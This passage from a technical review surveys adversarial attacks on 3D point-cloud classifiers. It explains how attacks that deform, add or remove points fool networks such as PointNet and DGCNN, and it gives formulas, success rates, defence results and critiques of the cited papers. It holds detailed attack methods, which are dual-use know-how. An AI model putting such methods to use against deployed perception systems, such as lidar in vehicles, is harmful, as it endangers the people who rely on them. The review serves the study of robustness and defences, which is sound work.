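These budgets are also large. In a cloud that fits in a ball of radius 1, a budget of 0.18 per coordinate lets a point move by up to 0.31 (√3 × 0.18), and a budget of 0.45 lets it move by up to 0.78. In Xiang and colleagues' attack, most points moved by less than 0.005.

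### Deforming the whole shape

Liu, Yu and Su had already argued for large changes in 2019, reasoning that small shifts spread over all points are easily lost when a scanner or a cleaning step processes the cloud, while a continuous change of shape may survive. Their resampling attack repeatedly shifts the points along the gradient, builds a surface through the shifted points, and spreads some of them evenly over that surface, leaving those with the largest gradients in place. A stray point thus becomes the tip of a bump with other points on its sides, which makes it harder to detect for a defence that looks for isolated points.

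The cage-based attack, CageAttack, doesn't choose a shift for each point separately. It encloses the object in a cage, a coarse closed mesh, and moves the corners of the cage. To build the cage, the attacker starts with a sphere around the object, divides its triangles more finely where the object is strongly curved or dense, and fits the corners to the surface in 2,000 optimisation steps. Each point of the cloud is then a weighted average of the cage corners cⱼ:

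pᵢ = Σⱼ λᵢⱼcⱼ, with λᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ λᵢⱼ = 1

If the corners move by Δcⱼ, point i moves by Σⱼ λᵢⱼΔcⱼ. No point can move farther than the corner that moves farthest. Nearby points have similar weights, so they tend to move together. The attacker minimises the usual sum of misclassification and distance terms, but adjusts the positions of the corners instead of the individual points.

CageAttack reached 100% untargeted success on all six networks that Tang and colleagues attacked directly. The ModelNet40 clouds it made to fool PointNet also fooled DGCNN 68.6% of the time and PointNet++ 66.0%, but the newer PointMLP only 20.5%. Tang and colleagues tuned each attack for its highest success rate on the network it attacked directly, without a common budget, so the transfer rates compare attacks that moved the points by different amounts.

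MAT-Adv deforms an object from the inside, using its medial axis. This axis consists of the centres of the largest spheres that fit inside the shape. For a solid, straight rod, it is the line through the middle. The spheres fill the shape, so their centres and radii together describe all of it.

An autoencoder turns the cloud into 128 spheres, each with a centre, a radius and some additional features. The attack changes these values, and the decoder places eight points on each sphere and refines their positions, which gives 1,024 points again. If Θ is the original description and Δ the change, the attacker minimises

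f(Decode(Θ + Δ)) + λ₁·D_C + λ₂·‖Δ‖

where D_C is the Chamfer distance. At each step the attack also switches off the changes to a random half of the spheres, so success can't depend on a few of them. With a budget of 0.45, this raised transfer from PointNet to PointConv, a network based on convolutions, from 20.9% to 40.8% on ShapeNet Part. Against DGCNN the gain was much smaller, from 43.5% to 48.0%.

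Rebuilding a cloud through an autoencoder changes it even without an attack, and that alone could cause errors. But when Tang and colleagues rebuilt unattacked clouds with eight points per sphere, networks trained on the original clouds lost at most 1.2 percentage points of accuracy on the rebuilt ones.

With the smaller budget of 0.18, MAT-Adv fooled PointNet, the source network, 81.0% of the time, compared with 100% for AdvPC and AOF. Its clouds transferred better than theirs, fooling PointNet++ 29.9% of the time and DGCNN 29.0%. This advantage depends on the source network. When the clouds were made to fool PointConv and tested on PointNet++, AdvPC succeeded 21.9% of the time and MAT-Adv 13.2%.

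### Moving only a few points

CageAttack and MAT-Adv can move every point, whereas SCP, the attack introduced in *Less Is More*, moves as few as possible. Earlier sparse attacks evaluated each point separately, but when a network combines neighbouring points, shifting two together may have an effect that shifting either alone would not. SCP therefore searches for points that work well as a group.

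The attack first selects the 256 points with the largest gradients as candidates. It then uses second derivatives, which describe how the effect of moving one point changes when another moves. Starting from a small group, the attack adds a candidate only if the misclassification loss stays convex, or nearly convex, over the shifts of the group. A loss is convex if its graph curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl. Finally, the attack optimises the shifts of the chosen points in the same way as 3D-Adv.

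Convexity helps because of Jensen's inequality. The attacker wants a low misclassification loss, and for a strictly convex loss L, a mixture of different shifts δᵢ with positive weights αᵢ that add up to 1 satisfies

L(Σᵢ αᵢδᵢ) < Σᵢ αᵢL(δᵢ)

The mixture is a better attack than the average of the single shifts. (*Less Is More* prints this inequality reversed, which doesn't follow from convexity.) Beating the average is weaker than the claim that the joint effect exceeds the sum of the individual effects, so the evidence for the method is mainly its results.

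On ModelNet40, SCP fooled four networks every time, moving an average of 34 points for PointNet, 62 for DGCNN and about 50 for each of two newer networks. The attack from *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* succeeded 89.4% of the time on PointNet, moving 36 points, and 73.6% of the time on DGCNN, moving 138.

Moving fewer points means moving each one farther. With only two points, SCP still fooled PointNet 87.8% of the time, with an L₂ distance of 0.45. If both points moved equally far, each moved about 0.32, nearly a third of the ball's radius. With 34 points the distance was 0.52, or about 0.09 per point. Tang and colleagues found lower distortion than in dense attacks on most measures, but they did not compare SCP with 3D-Adv, a dense attack whose average distance was only 0.30, even for the harder targeted attempts. The two attacks were tested on different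 objects, so the comparison is rough, but SCP seems to reduce the number of points moved more than the total movement. The SCP experiments did not test transfer or defences.

### CoSA and the shared subspace

*Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoSA, an attack based on the idea that networks trained on the same classes respond to similar large-scale features of a shape. A shift built from these features should transfer better to other networks than one that follows a single network's gradients point by point.

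An autoencoder first compresses each cloud into a code of 384 numbers. For every class, the attacker groups the codes into five clusters and keeps the cluster centres as prototypes, which correspond to five typical chairs or five typical bottles. The code of the cloud under attack then becomes a weighted mixture of its class's prototypes, written Dα, where D holds the prototypes and α the weights. The attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the prototypes:

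z' = (D + UΓ)α

U contains three directions in the space of codes, and Γ sets how far each prototype moves along them. The change is "low-rank" because all five prototypes move along the same three directions. The decoder turns z' into a cloud, and the attacker clips it to the budget.

With a budget of 0.18 on ModelNet40, CoSA fooled PointNet 97.7% of the time. The same clouds fooled DGCNN in 55.1% of cases, PCT (a transformer network) in 48.8% and PointMamba, a more recent design, in 62.7%. Tang and colleagues also ran the attack without one or both of its components:

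| Version of CoSA | PointNet (attacked directly) | DGCNN | PCT | PointMamba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither component | 92.7% | 27.4% | 18.5% | 23.6% |
| Low-rank change only | 96.1% | 32.2% | 23.8% | 25.2% |
| Prototypes only | 95.3% | 52.3% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Both | 97.7% | 55.1% | 48.8% | 62.7% |

The prototypes account for most of the gain. Adding the low-rank change to them raises transfer by only about 3 percentage points. This may be because the optimiser chooses U and Γ together for a single cloud in the published objective. One freely chosen direction is enough to reach any code, so the low-rank form doesn't rule out any result, although it may influence which one the optimiser finds.

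Some of the transfer gained by using prototypes may come from approximating the object rather than from the optimised change. A mixture of five typical chairs only approximates a particular chair, so the object changes before the attack begins. Running the target networks on clouds rebuilt from prototypes, without any attack, would separate the two effects.

### How undefendable the attacks are

The papers on CageAttack and MAT-Adv both have "undefendable" in their titles. Tang and colleagues use the word to mean that an attack is robust against common defences, which is a matter of degree. The table lists success rates against PointNet when the attacker computes the adversarial cloud on PointNet without accounting for the defence. Simple random sampling (SRS) deletes points at random, DUP-Net removes outliers and then adds new points, and IF-Defense rebuilds the surface. Adversarial training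 trains the classifier on attacked examples.

| Defence | CageAttack (ModelNet40, no fixed budget) | MAT-Adv (ShapeNet Part, budget 0.45) | CoSA (ModelNet40, budget 0.45) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SRS | 85.2% | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| SOR | 67.6% | 71.6% | 60.5% |
| DUP-Net | 52.0% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| IF-Defense | 25.2% | 42.0% | Not tested |
| Adversarial training | Not tested | 29.1% | 38.2% |

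Random deletion hardly affects these attacks, but each succeeds less than half the time against the strongest defence it was tested against. With the smaller budget of 0.18, CoSA's success rate fell to 23.5% under adversarial training. Adversarial training also reversed the ranking on ShapeNet Part, where the older AOF succeeded 64.6% of the time and AdvPC 58.8%, about twice MAT-Adv's 29.1%.

The result also depends on the victim model. After IF-Defense, CageAttack succeeded 23.2% of the time on PointNet++ but 71.6% on PCT, so on some networks the attack resists every defence in the test. Attacking an unknown network that also has a defence is harder. MAT-Adv clouds computed on PointNet fooled PointNet++, DGCNN and PointConv only 11% to 13% of the time after IF-Defense, even with a budget of 0.45.

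The papers on CageAttack, MAT-Adv, SCP and CoSA have the same first author, Keke Tang, and the figures for rival attacks come from those same papers. Independent tests would make the rankings more reliable.

### Hard to notice or likely to transfer

Attacks that shift points further usually transfer better to other models. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change one setting of a single attack. When Tang and colleagues gave more weight to CoSA's distance penalty, which favors smaller shifts, transfer gradually fell, while success on PointNet stayed fairly stable. For MAT-Adv, raising the shift budget from 0.18 to 0.45 increased the PointNet-to-PointNet++ transfer rate from 29.9% to 54.1%.

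The pattern is less regular across different attacks. The next table combines two sets of results from the CoSA experiments on ModelNet40. The Chamfer distance is the average for clouds computed on PointNet. The transfer rate is the mean over DGCNN, PCT and PointMamba with a budget of 0.18. PF-Attack, the only attack in the table not yet introduced, randomly splits its shift into parts and optimises them together.

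| Attack | Chamfer distance (× 10⁻³) | Mean transfer rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3D-Adv | 0.04 | 2.5% |
| KNN | 0.46 | 6.2% |
| AdvPC | 0.89 | 22.6% |
| AOF | 1.66 | 30.5% |
| CoSA | 1.75 | 55.5% |
| PF-Attack | 2.53 | 28.8% |

From 3D-Adv to AOF, the attacks that change the cloud more also transfer better to other models. But CoSA transfers much better than AOF with almost the same Chamfer distance, and PF-Attack changes the cloud more than either without transferring better. The direction of a shift matters as well as its size, so a better attack can improve transfer without making the change more visible, as measured by Chamfer distance. A larger budget doesn't always help much either. Raising CoSA's budget from 0.18 to 0.45 increased its success against DGCNN by only 3 percentage points.

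The dataset affects transfer at least as much. With the same budget of 0.18, KNN clouds computed on PointNet fooled DGCNN 6.0% of the time on ModelNet40 and 49.3% of the time on the real scans of ScanObjectNN. In the MAT-Adv paper, Tang and colleagues also saw higher transfer on ScanObjectNN. They attributed it to weaker classifiers, whose predictions are less certain on noisy and incomplete objects and so easier to change. A high transfer rate on real scans may therefore reflect the weakness of the target network more than the strength of the attack.

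How noticeable a change is also depends on the measure. A cage can visibly bend a whole chair back and still leave a smooth, believable chair, while a single stray point is easy to see but barely changes the Chamfer distance. Tang and colleagues asked ten people to pick the most plausible of five attacked versions of each of 100 objects. The participants chose CageAttack 64.0% of the time, HiT 20.7% and IFGM 1.5%. Because they had to pick one of the five, the study ranks the attacks against each other but doesn't measure how often a person would fail to notice that an object had been altered.

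## Attacks that add points

An attacker who adds a point has to choose its position from anywhere in space. An attack that shifts points can start from their existing positions and gradients, but a new point has neither until it is placed. For a single point, the attacker could try every position on a grid. A grid with a spacing of 0.05 has about 33,500 positions inside a ball of radius 1, and a computer can run the network on each one. But most attacks need dozens of points, and there are more than 560 million ways to place just two, so trying every combination is impractical.

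Placing new points at random and then moving them along the gradient often fails too. In PointNet, a point that lands in the upper-bound set is not the maximum for any feature in max pooling, so its gradient is zero and gives the optimiser no direction to move it.

### Initialise and shift

Xiang and colleagues avoid this problem by starting each new point on top of an old one. Their method, which they call initialise-and-shift, has three steps:

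1. Copy some of the cloud's critical points and leave each copy exactly on its original.
2. Minimise the usual sum of misclassification and distance, f(x') + λ·D, moving only the copies.
3. Discard the copies that have barely moved, because they don't change the shape.

A copy of a critical point has the same feature values as its original, so the two tie for the maximum in at least one feature. A tiny move in the right direction raises that pooled feature. A copy of any other point may have to move some distance before one of its features exceeds a maximum, and until then its gradient is zero.

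Once the copies are in place, the optimiser shifts them as it would shift original points, but with 100 copies it adjusts only 300 coordinates instead of 3,072. The original points stay where they are. In the earlier toy example, shifting B changed its features from (1, 4) to (4, 1) and the pooled features from (3, 4) to (4, 1). If the attacker instead moves a copy of B to the same place, the original B keeps the second pooled feature at 4, and the pooled features become (4, 4).

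Copying points without moving them doesn't change PointNet's output, because repeating a value never changes a maximum. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* states this for point-based networks in general, but it doesn't hold for DGCNN. In DGCNN, a copy is at distance zero from its original and takes up one of the 20 neighbour places, so copying alone can change the features.

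### Many near points or a few far ones

The method succeeded in all 2,250 targeted attempts on PointNet, whether it minimised the Hausdorff or the Chamfer distance. It added an average of 88 points with Hausdorff and 51 with Chamfer, but the points added with Chamfer were more than twice as far from the object.

Under the Hausdorff distance, once one copy has moved off the surface, all the others can move equally far without adding to the penalty, so many end up slightly off the surface. Under the Chamfer distance, every copy that moves adds to the penalty, so copies that contribute little to the attack drift back, while a very effective copy can move far and add only a little to the penalty. This leaves a few obvious outliers. Xiang and colleagues suggest combining the two distances and weighting them to suit the attacker's aim.

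Harder targets required placing points farther from the object rather than adding many more. Under the Hausdorff distance, the attack added 93 points for the easiest pair of classes and 99 for the hardest, but the farthest added point was roughly 0.02 from the object for the easiest pair and roughly 0.14 for the hardest.

These counts include an added point only if it is critical in the finished cloud and lies more than 0.01 from the nearest original point. They leave out copies that moved without becoming critical, although a person looking at the cloud could still see them.

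### Clusters and small objects

Because scattered points look like noise, Xiang and colleagues also tried adding one to three compact shapes, which a person might take for separate, harmless objects near the real one. This is harder because the new points must all fit into a few small regions. Points also tend to get stuck near their starting positions, so the attacker needs to find good regions before the optimisation begins.

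To find them, the attack looks at objects of the target class. To make the network mistake a bottle for a vase, for example, it picks eight vases at random and selects from each the 32 critical points that supply the most features. It then groups these 256 points with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points lying close together and marks isolated ones as outliers. The attack keeps the largest one, two or three groups, and drops or repeats points until each group has 32.

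These starting points already produce high values for features that matter for vases, which helps because the attack can only raise feature values. The method probably also benefits from the dataset. Xiang and colleagues used a version of ModelNet40 in which all objects have a standard orientation, so the critical points of different vases are likely to fall in similar places.

The optimiser then moves the points of each cluster Sᵢ to minimise

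f(x') + λ·Σᵢ [D_far(Sᵢ) + μ·D_C(S₀, Sᵢ)]

D_far is the largest distance between any two points of the cluster, so this term keeps the cluster small. D_C is the Chamfer distance from the cluster to the original object S₀, and it pulls the cluster towards the surface. The weight μ was 0.1, which favoured keeping the cluster small over keeping it close to the surface.

The version with objects places a miniature aeroplane of 64 points at the centre of each group. The aeroplane is 30% of its original size and can face any direction. This version replaces D_far with a penalty that measures how far the aeroplane's points move from their original arrangement. Xiang and colleagues chose aeroplanes to represent small drones hovering around the object.

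The table shows the targeted success rates on PointNet. The hardest pair is the combination of original and target class with the lowest success rate.

| Shapes added | Clusters, all pairs | Clusters, hardest pair | Average cluster width | Objects, all pairs | Objects, hardest pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 78.8% | 4% | 0.54 | 54.6% | 8% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 64% | 0.31 | 93.8% | 20% |
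| 3 | 99.3% | 80% | 0.18 | 97.3% | 56% |

A single cluster was not very compact. Its width was 0.54, more than a quarter of the width of the ball that holds the whole object. Three clusters could each be a third as wide as the single one. Results also varied widely between classes, which the averages don't show. Each pair had 25 attempts, so a rate of 4% means one success. The aeroplanes did worse overall, despite having twice as many points, because their shape was nearly fixed.

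### Transfer to other networks

Xiang and colleagues then tested the clouds they had made for PointNet on four other models. Two of these were also PointNets, one trained with augmented (randomly altered) data and one with different starting weights. The clouds hardly ever produced the intended label, so any wrong label counts as a success in the table.

| Attack | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PointNet, augmented training data | PointNet, different starting weights |
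| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shifted points | 3.9% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Added points, Hausdorff | 8.9% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Added points, Chamfer | 3.6% | 7.4% | 5.7% | 7.8% |
| Three clusters | 8.9% | 16.9% | 46.5% | 48.3% |
| Three objects | 9.6% | 16.5% | 34.5% | 39.2% |

Fourteen of the 20 rates are below 10%. Some of these may partly reflect ordinary mistakes, since DGCNN misclassifies about 7% of ModelNet40 objects without any attack. Its error rate may be lower on the ten large classes used in this test. Scattered points transferred poorly even between two PointNets that differed only in their starting weights.

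Clusters and objects did much better on the retrained PointNets, likely for two reasons. They start from the critical points of real objects in the target class, and two PointNets trained on the same shapes may rely on similar regions. A clump of added points may also confuse a PointNet wherever it is, as a single distant point confused the small max-pooling network of Nikolentzos and Skianis. Adding clusters at random positions would show how much of the 48.3% comes from clutter alone, but Xiang and colleagues don't report such a test.

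### Adding as few points as possible

Adding points has received less attention since then than shifting them. *APC* (2026), a defence paper, cites two works on adding in its review of earlier attacks, and the CoSA paper by Tang and colleagues cites one in its own review. Later work on adding has mostly tried to use fewer points or keep them closer to the object.

*Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* introduces a way to reduce the number of added points with gradients. Each copy gets a switch aᵢ, which can take any value from 0 to 1. The attack copies randomly chosen points and minimises

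λ₁·Σᵢ aᵢ + λ₂·D(P, P') + h(P')

Here h is the misclassification term, D is a two-sided Chamfer or Hausdorff distance between the original cloud P and the attacked cloud P', and the sum of the switches is a proxy for the number of points. Each switch multiplies its copy's shift, so a copy with a switch of 0 stays on the point it was copied from. At the end, the attack drops these copies and keeps the rest.

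This untargeted attack fooled PointNet 89.0% of the time on ModelNet40 and 90.4% on the real scans of ScanObjectNN, adding 38 points on average in both cases. The shifting version needed 36 points to reach 89.4% on ModelNet40. Adding points can only raise pooled features, but this restriction weakened the attack very little here.

The paper also reports a large improvement over the method of Xiang and colleagues, which in the paper's tests fooled PointNet only 73.6% of the time with 200 added points. That comparison is doubtful because the paper's version of the method was probably weaker than the original, which reached 100% on the harder, targeted task with far fewer counted points. The paper's count is also exactly 200 on both datasets, which suggests that it includes every copy, even those that Xiang and colleagues would have discarded.

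The paper also compares starting positions for added points, using a simpler attack that places them either at randomly chosen locations or at critical points. On ModelNet40, the attack succeeded 47.6% of the time with critical points and 43.9% with random locations, adding about 120 points in each case. On ScanObjectNN, random locations did slightly better. Critical points are a sensible place to start, but an attack may not need them if it can move the added points far enough.

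### Staying close to the surface

A penalty on distance discourages outliers but doesn't rule them out. *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* (Arya, Naderi and Kasaei, 2021) instead strictly limits the attack to at most n added points, each within a distance ε of an original point.

Their attack copies the n points with the largest gradients and moves the copies in the direction that raises the classification loss. If a copy p ends up too far from its nearest original point q, the attack pulls it back along the line between them:

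p_new = q + ε·(p − q)/‖p − q‖

These limits make it easy for a copy to get stuck in a position where every small step makes the attack worse, even though a much better position exists elsewhere on the object. Arya and colleagues start with steps of 0.1, at least as large as the distance limit, so that copies can travel across the surface from one original point to the next. The steps then shrink over 500 iterations. A copy with a gradient of zero moves in a random direction, which gives it a chance to reach a place where it affects the output.

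With 100 points and ε = 0.05, this schedule fooled PointNet 77.6% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a constant step size. Starting with smaller steps and then shrinking them raised the rate only to 70.1%, so most of the gain came from the large early steps.

The added points also tended to move apart. When two were close together, one masked the other's effect. Max pooling would produce this, since nearby points have similar features and it keeps only the larger value of each.

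The next table gives untargeted success rates under four pairs of limits. The average distance between neighbouring points in the original clouds was about 0.05.

| Limits | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PointNet on ScanObjectNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 points within 0.05 | 36.5% | 21.0% | 12.6% | 59.0% |
| 100 points within 0.05 | 77.6% | 52.5% | 29.3% | 84.7% |
| 25 points within 0.1 | 88.5% | 56.5% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
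| 100 points within 0.1 | 99.5% | 97.0% | 60.0% | 99.4% |

The first three networks were trained and tested on ModelNet40. On PointNet, doubling the allowed distance helped the attack more than quadrupling the number of points. On PointNet++ and DGCNN, the two changes had about the same effect. DGCNN was the hardest to fool under every pair of limits.

These results also cast doubt on how close the minimal attack's added points stay to the object. Its paper reports an average Hausdorff distance of about 0.020 for the 38 added points and defines that distance without squaring, so the farthest point would typically be just 0.02 away. But Arya and colleagues reached only 59.5% on PointNet with 50 points within 0.05. The minimal attack may be much better, or its reported distances may be squared, in which case the farthest point was about 0.14 away. The two papers also scale their clouds differently,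 so the comparison is rough.

Added points are more effective when they are farther from the object, but they are also easier to detect. Statistical outlier removal (SOR) cut the success rate of a 100-point attack on PointNet from 99.5% to 9.5% at ε = 0.1, and from 77.6% to 31.8% at ε = 0.05, which left the attack more than three times as successful at the smaller ε.

### Sticks

Liu and colleagues considered separate clusters unrealistic when the cloud is supposed to show a single object, so they grew thin sticks from the object's surface instead. The attacker can't directly optimise the position, direction and length of every stick, because the step that places points along a stick isn't differentiable.

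The attack therefore begins by shifting the 100 points with the largest gradients, moving each coordinate by at most 0.5. It then draws a straight line from each shifted point to the nearest place on the surface and spreads points along the line, using more points for longer lines. This forms a stick with the shifted point at its tip, so the point doesn't float alone.

The attack builds the sticks from existing points, so it is a shifting attack in this report's terms, even though the sticks look like additions. It keeps a well-spread selection of the original points in place and moves the rest onto the sticks, leaving the total number unchanged. This thins out the surface, so the attack can lower PointNet's features as well as raise them.

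The sticks fooled PointNet 93.8% of the time, PointNet++ 85.4% and DGCNN 83.2%. After outlier removal, they still fooled PointNet 86.8% of the time, probably because most points on a stick have neighbours along it.

Arya and colleagues tested a version that only adds points, leaving the original cloud intact. With 100 new points within 0.1 of the object, it fooled PointNet 33.9% of the time and DGCNN only 4.8%. Keeping the original points may not explain the drop in success, because the sticks also had to be much shorter than in the original attack, which allows lengths of up to 0.87. The search method also mattered, as taking large early steps raised the success rate on PointNet to 48.4%.

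### A diffusion-based attack that moves points

A more recent attack also doesn't add points, although it is described that way. *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes using a diffusion model to create adversarial points and add them to a clean cloud. A diffusion model is a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic shapes by removing a little noise at a time.

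The method itself passes the entire clean cloud through these noise-removal steps. A code computed from an object of another class guides the process, and a penalty keeps the result close to the original. Part of that penalty is

(1/n)·Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x'ᵢ‖²

which compares each original point xᵢ with the generated point x'ᵢ that has the same number. This only works if both clouds have n points and each generated point has a counterpart. The attack therefore shifts points, and its results say little about how well networks withstand added ones.

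According to Zhao and colleagues, the attack fooled PointNet++, CurveNet and PointConv 86% to 87% of the time on ModelNet40 without using their gradients. SOR lowered these rates by less than 2 percentage points. However, the average Chamfer distance was 0.017, about ten times the value for CoSA, although the two papers scale their clouds differently. Because the guiding code comes from another class, some objects may have started to resemble that class, which would make the new label partly right. Asking people to classify the altered clouds would show how often this happens.

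## Attacks that remove points

An attacker who removes points can only choose which ones to delete. The remaining points stay where they were, so, as Naderi and Bajić note, the attacked cloud still lies entirely on the object's surface. Removing one point rarely changes the label, so the attacker usually has to remove more. In a cloud of 1,024 points, the attacker can find the best single point to remove by running the network 1,024 times, but there are more than 10²⁰⁰ ways to choose 200 points, which is too many to test.

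Attacks normally use gradients to find effective changes. A gradient describes the effect of a small change, such as moving a point slightly, but a point can't be partly removed. Much of the research on removal therefore looks for a differentiable substitute, according to *Robust 3D Point Clouds Classification based on Declarative Defenders* (2024). The best-known substitute comes from Zheng and colleagues, who treat removing a point as shifting it to the centre of the cloud.

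### Removal as a shift to the centre

Zheng and colleagues reason that the outer points of a cloud describe the object's shape. Aligned clouds all have their centre at the same position, so a point there gives almost no information about the object's class.

In PointNet, shifting a point to the centre gives exactly the same max-pooling result as deleting it, provided that none of the point's features at its new position exceeds the maximum over the remaining points. The number of points shifted there doesn't matter, because copies don't change a maximum. This ignores PointNet's two alignment sub-networks. The match is less exact for DGCNN, because points piled up at the centre can change the neighbour lists of other points.

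To test the idea, Zheng and colleagues made thousands of pairs of clouds. They deleted 100 of the 1,024 points from one cloud in each pair and moved the same 100 points to the centre in the other. They chose the points at random, by a farthest-point rule or by their own saliency score. With each selection method, PointNet gave both clouds the same label, correct or not, in more than 95% of pairs.

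The result for points chosen by saliency is the most informative. Deleting 100 random points seldom changes PointNet's label, so the pairs with random points would mostly agree anyway. The test also covers only PointNet. It includes only complete moves to the centre, while the attack predicts the effect of such a move from the gradient at the point's starting position.

### The saliency score

The score estimates how much the classification loss would rise if a point disappeared, so a high score means the point supports the correct label.

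The attacker first finds the centre x_c by taking the median of the x, y and z coordinates separately. A few stray points hardly affect a median. The distance of point i from the centre is

rᵢ = ‖xᵢ − x_c‖

The attacker then needs the change in the loss as the point moves directly towards or away from the centre. This is the part of the point's ordinary gradient that lies along that line:

∂L/∂rᵢ = ∇L(xᵢ) · (xᵢ − x_c)/rᵢ

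Moving the point inwards by a small distance δ changes the loss by about −(∂L/∂rᵢ)·δ. The simplest score would therefore be −∂L/∂rᵢ, but it ignores how far the point has to travel. Zheng and colleagues replace r with a rescaled distance ρ = r^(−α), where α is a positive number that the attacker chooses. This quantity grows as the point moves inwards, and the chain rule gives

∂L/∂ρᵢ = −(1/α) · (∂L/∂rᵢ) · rᵢ^(1+α)

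The factor 1/α is the same for every point and doesn't affect the ranking. Dropping it leaves the saliency score:

sᵢ = −(∂L/∂rᵢ) · rᵢ^(1+α)

With α = 0, this last formula multiplies the slope by the distance to the centre, which is the usual straight-line estimate for the whole move. A larger α gives outer points more weight. Zheng and colleagues used α = 1, so the score grows with the square of the distance. If −∂L/∂r is 2 for two points at distances of 0.9 and 0.3, their scores are 1.62 and 0.18.

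### Removing a few points at a time

The attack removes points in rounds:

1. Find the centre of the remaining points and compute a score for each.
2. Remove the five points with the highest scores.
3. Repeat until the budget is used up, which takes 40 rounds for 200 points.

(The pseudocode in the paper swaps "highest" and "lowest", but its text and formula agree with the order given here.)

Rescoring matters because removing one point can change how much the others matter. When a critical point in PointNet disappears, a neighbour that had scored zero may take over most of its features. An attacker who scored the points only once would leave that neighbour in place, and the pooled features would hardly fall. Rescoring after every five removals lets the attacker find and remove such replacements too. Zheng and colleagues found that more rounds made the attack stronger.

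The table shows accuracy after 200 of 1,024 points are removed. 3D-MNIST is a set of handwritten digits converted to point clouds. A range in the random column covers accuracy with anywhere from 0 to 200 points removed.

| Network | ModelNet40, random | ModelNet40, highest scores | 3D-MNIST, random | 3D-MNIST, highest scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointNet | 87.7% | 44.3% | 94.8% | 49.2% |
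| PointNet++ | 88–90% | 58.5% | 95–96% | 59.5% |
| DGCNN | 89–91% | 64.2% | 96–97% | 76.4% |

The best strategy based on critical points alone was to remove those that supply the most maxima, which reduced PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 to 58.1%. It probably did worse than the saliency score because it counts the features a point supplies, regardless of which class they favour. A point may supply ten maxima that all favour a wrong class, in which case removing it would help the classifier. The saliency score accounts for this because it uses the gradient of the loss.

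Removing the points with the lowest scores made the networks slightly more accurate, up to 91.4% for PointNet on ModelNet40. Defenders can't clean the input this way, however, because computing the scores requires the correct label.

Zheng and colleagues concluded that DGCNN is the most robust of the three networks and suggested that it makes up for missing points by using both local and global structure. Later tests with the same saliency score don't confirm this ranking. In *No-Box Attacks on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2022), Naderi, Dinesh and colleagues removed 200 points using this score and measured an accuracy of about 62% for PointNet++ and 57% for DGCNN. PointNet was the least robust in both papers, and its accuracy fell to 33% in the later one.

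### Other ways of choosing points

Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, don't need to move points to the centre, because they use PointNet's structure directly. When a critical point disappears, each feature it supplied falls to the second-highest value in the cloud, and the attacker can read that value off. The class-dependent importance of point i is

Iᵢ = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ · (highest value of feature j − second-highest value of feature j)

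Here gᵢⱼ is the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to feature j of point i. It is zero unless point i has the maximum value for that feature. The drop in each feature is therefore exact, and only the classifier's response to that drop is approximate.

In the earlier toy example, A has features (3, 0), B has (1, 4) and C has (2, 1). Suppose the correct class's score rises by 2 for each unit of the first feature and by 0.5 for each unit of the second. Removing A would lower the first feature by 1, so A's importance is 2. Removing B would lower the second feature by 3, so B's importance is 1.5. C's importance is 0 because it supplies neither maximum. But once the attacker has removed A, C supplies the maximum for the first feature and its importance rises to 2, more than B's. The attack therefore recomputes every importance after removing each point.

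This attack lowered PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 from 89.2% to 78.9% with 40 points removed and to 69.3% with 100. Removing another 100 lowered it only to 67.6%, far above the 44.3% that Zheng and colleagues reached with the same number. The two teams trained their own networks, which may explain part of the gap. The formula may also contribute, because it measures the effect of removing one point at a time. On a densely sampled surface, a point's neighbour often has nearly the same feature values, so removing either one alone appears to have little effect, and the attack may never start to clear the area. Zheng and colleagues' saliency score ignores the runner-up, and they report that the points it selects always form clusters.

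In *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, Wicker and Kwiatkowska test the critical points one by one rather than relying on estimates. Their attack goes through the critical points in random order, deleting one at a time and running the network after each deletion. It puts the point back if the probability of the correct label has risen, and otherwise leaves it out. The attack recomputes the critical points after each pass and stops when the label changes. It then tries to return each deleted point and leaves out only those whose return would restore the correct label. In one example, the network classified a car as a "sofa" with 26 points removed.

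They tested 200 objects from ModelNet40, with clouds of 2,048 points and five seconds of computing time per object. With up to a quarter of the points removed, PointNet's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 17.9%, compared with 79.4% for random removal. With up to half removed, it fell to 4.1%. (The paper's headline result, 0% accuracy after the loss of 6.5% of the input, is for the grid-based VoxNet, not for PointNet.)

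This attack can also work without gradients. Deleting a point changes PointNet's output scores only if the point is critical, provided that no weight in the classifier is zero, so an attacker who can see exact scores can find the critical points by trial and error. On objects cut from real lidar scans from a self-driving car, removing a quarter of the points without using gradients lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 49.5%, as far as the version with gradients did, but took 24 seconds per object instead of 5.

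Wicker and Kwiatkowska also claim that their method finds the smallest possible removal if it tries every order of the critical points. With 450 or more critical points, nobody could run that search. The rule for returning points may also break the guarantee. Removing either of two points alone can raise the correct label's probability, so the rule returns both, even if removing them together would change the label.

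### Choosing points from the shape alone

Naderi and colleagues asked whether an attacker needs the victim model. They described each point by 14 geometric features, such as its distance from the middle of the cloud, the number of points within 0.1 of it, and its distance from the average position of its neighbours, which is large at edges and corners. They fitted a weighted sum of these features to the saliency scores from PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN on the training objects. To attack a new cloud, they computed the sum for each point and removed the points with the highest values.

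The table shows the share of ModelNet40 objects that each network misclassified after the objects lost 200 points each. Naderi and colleagues call these figures success rates, but they include mistakes the networks make without any attack. PointConv, for example, misclassifies 11.5% of the unaltered objects.

| Network | Saliency | Geometry alone | Random |
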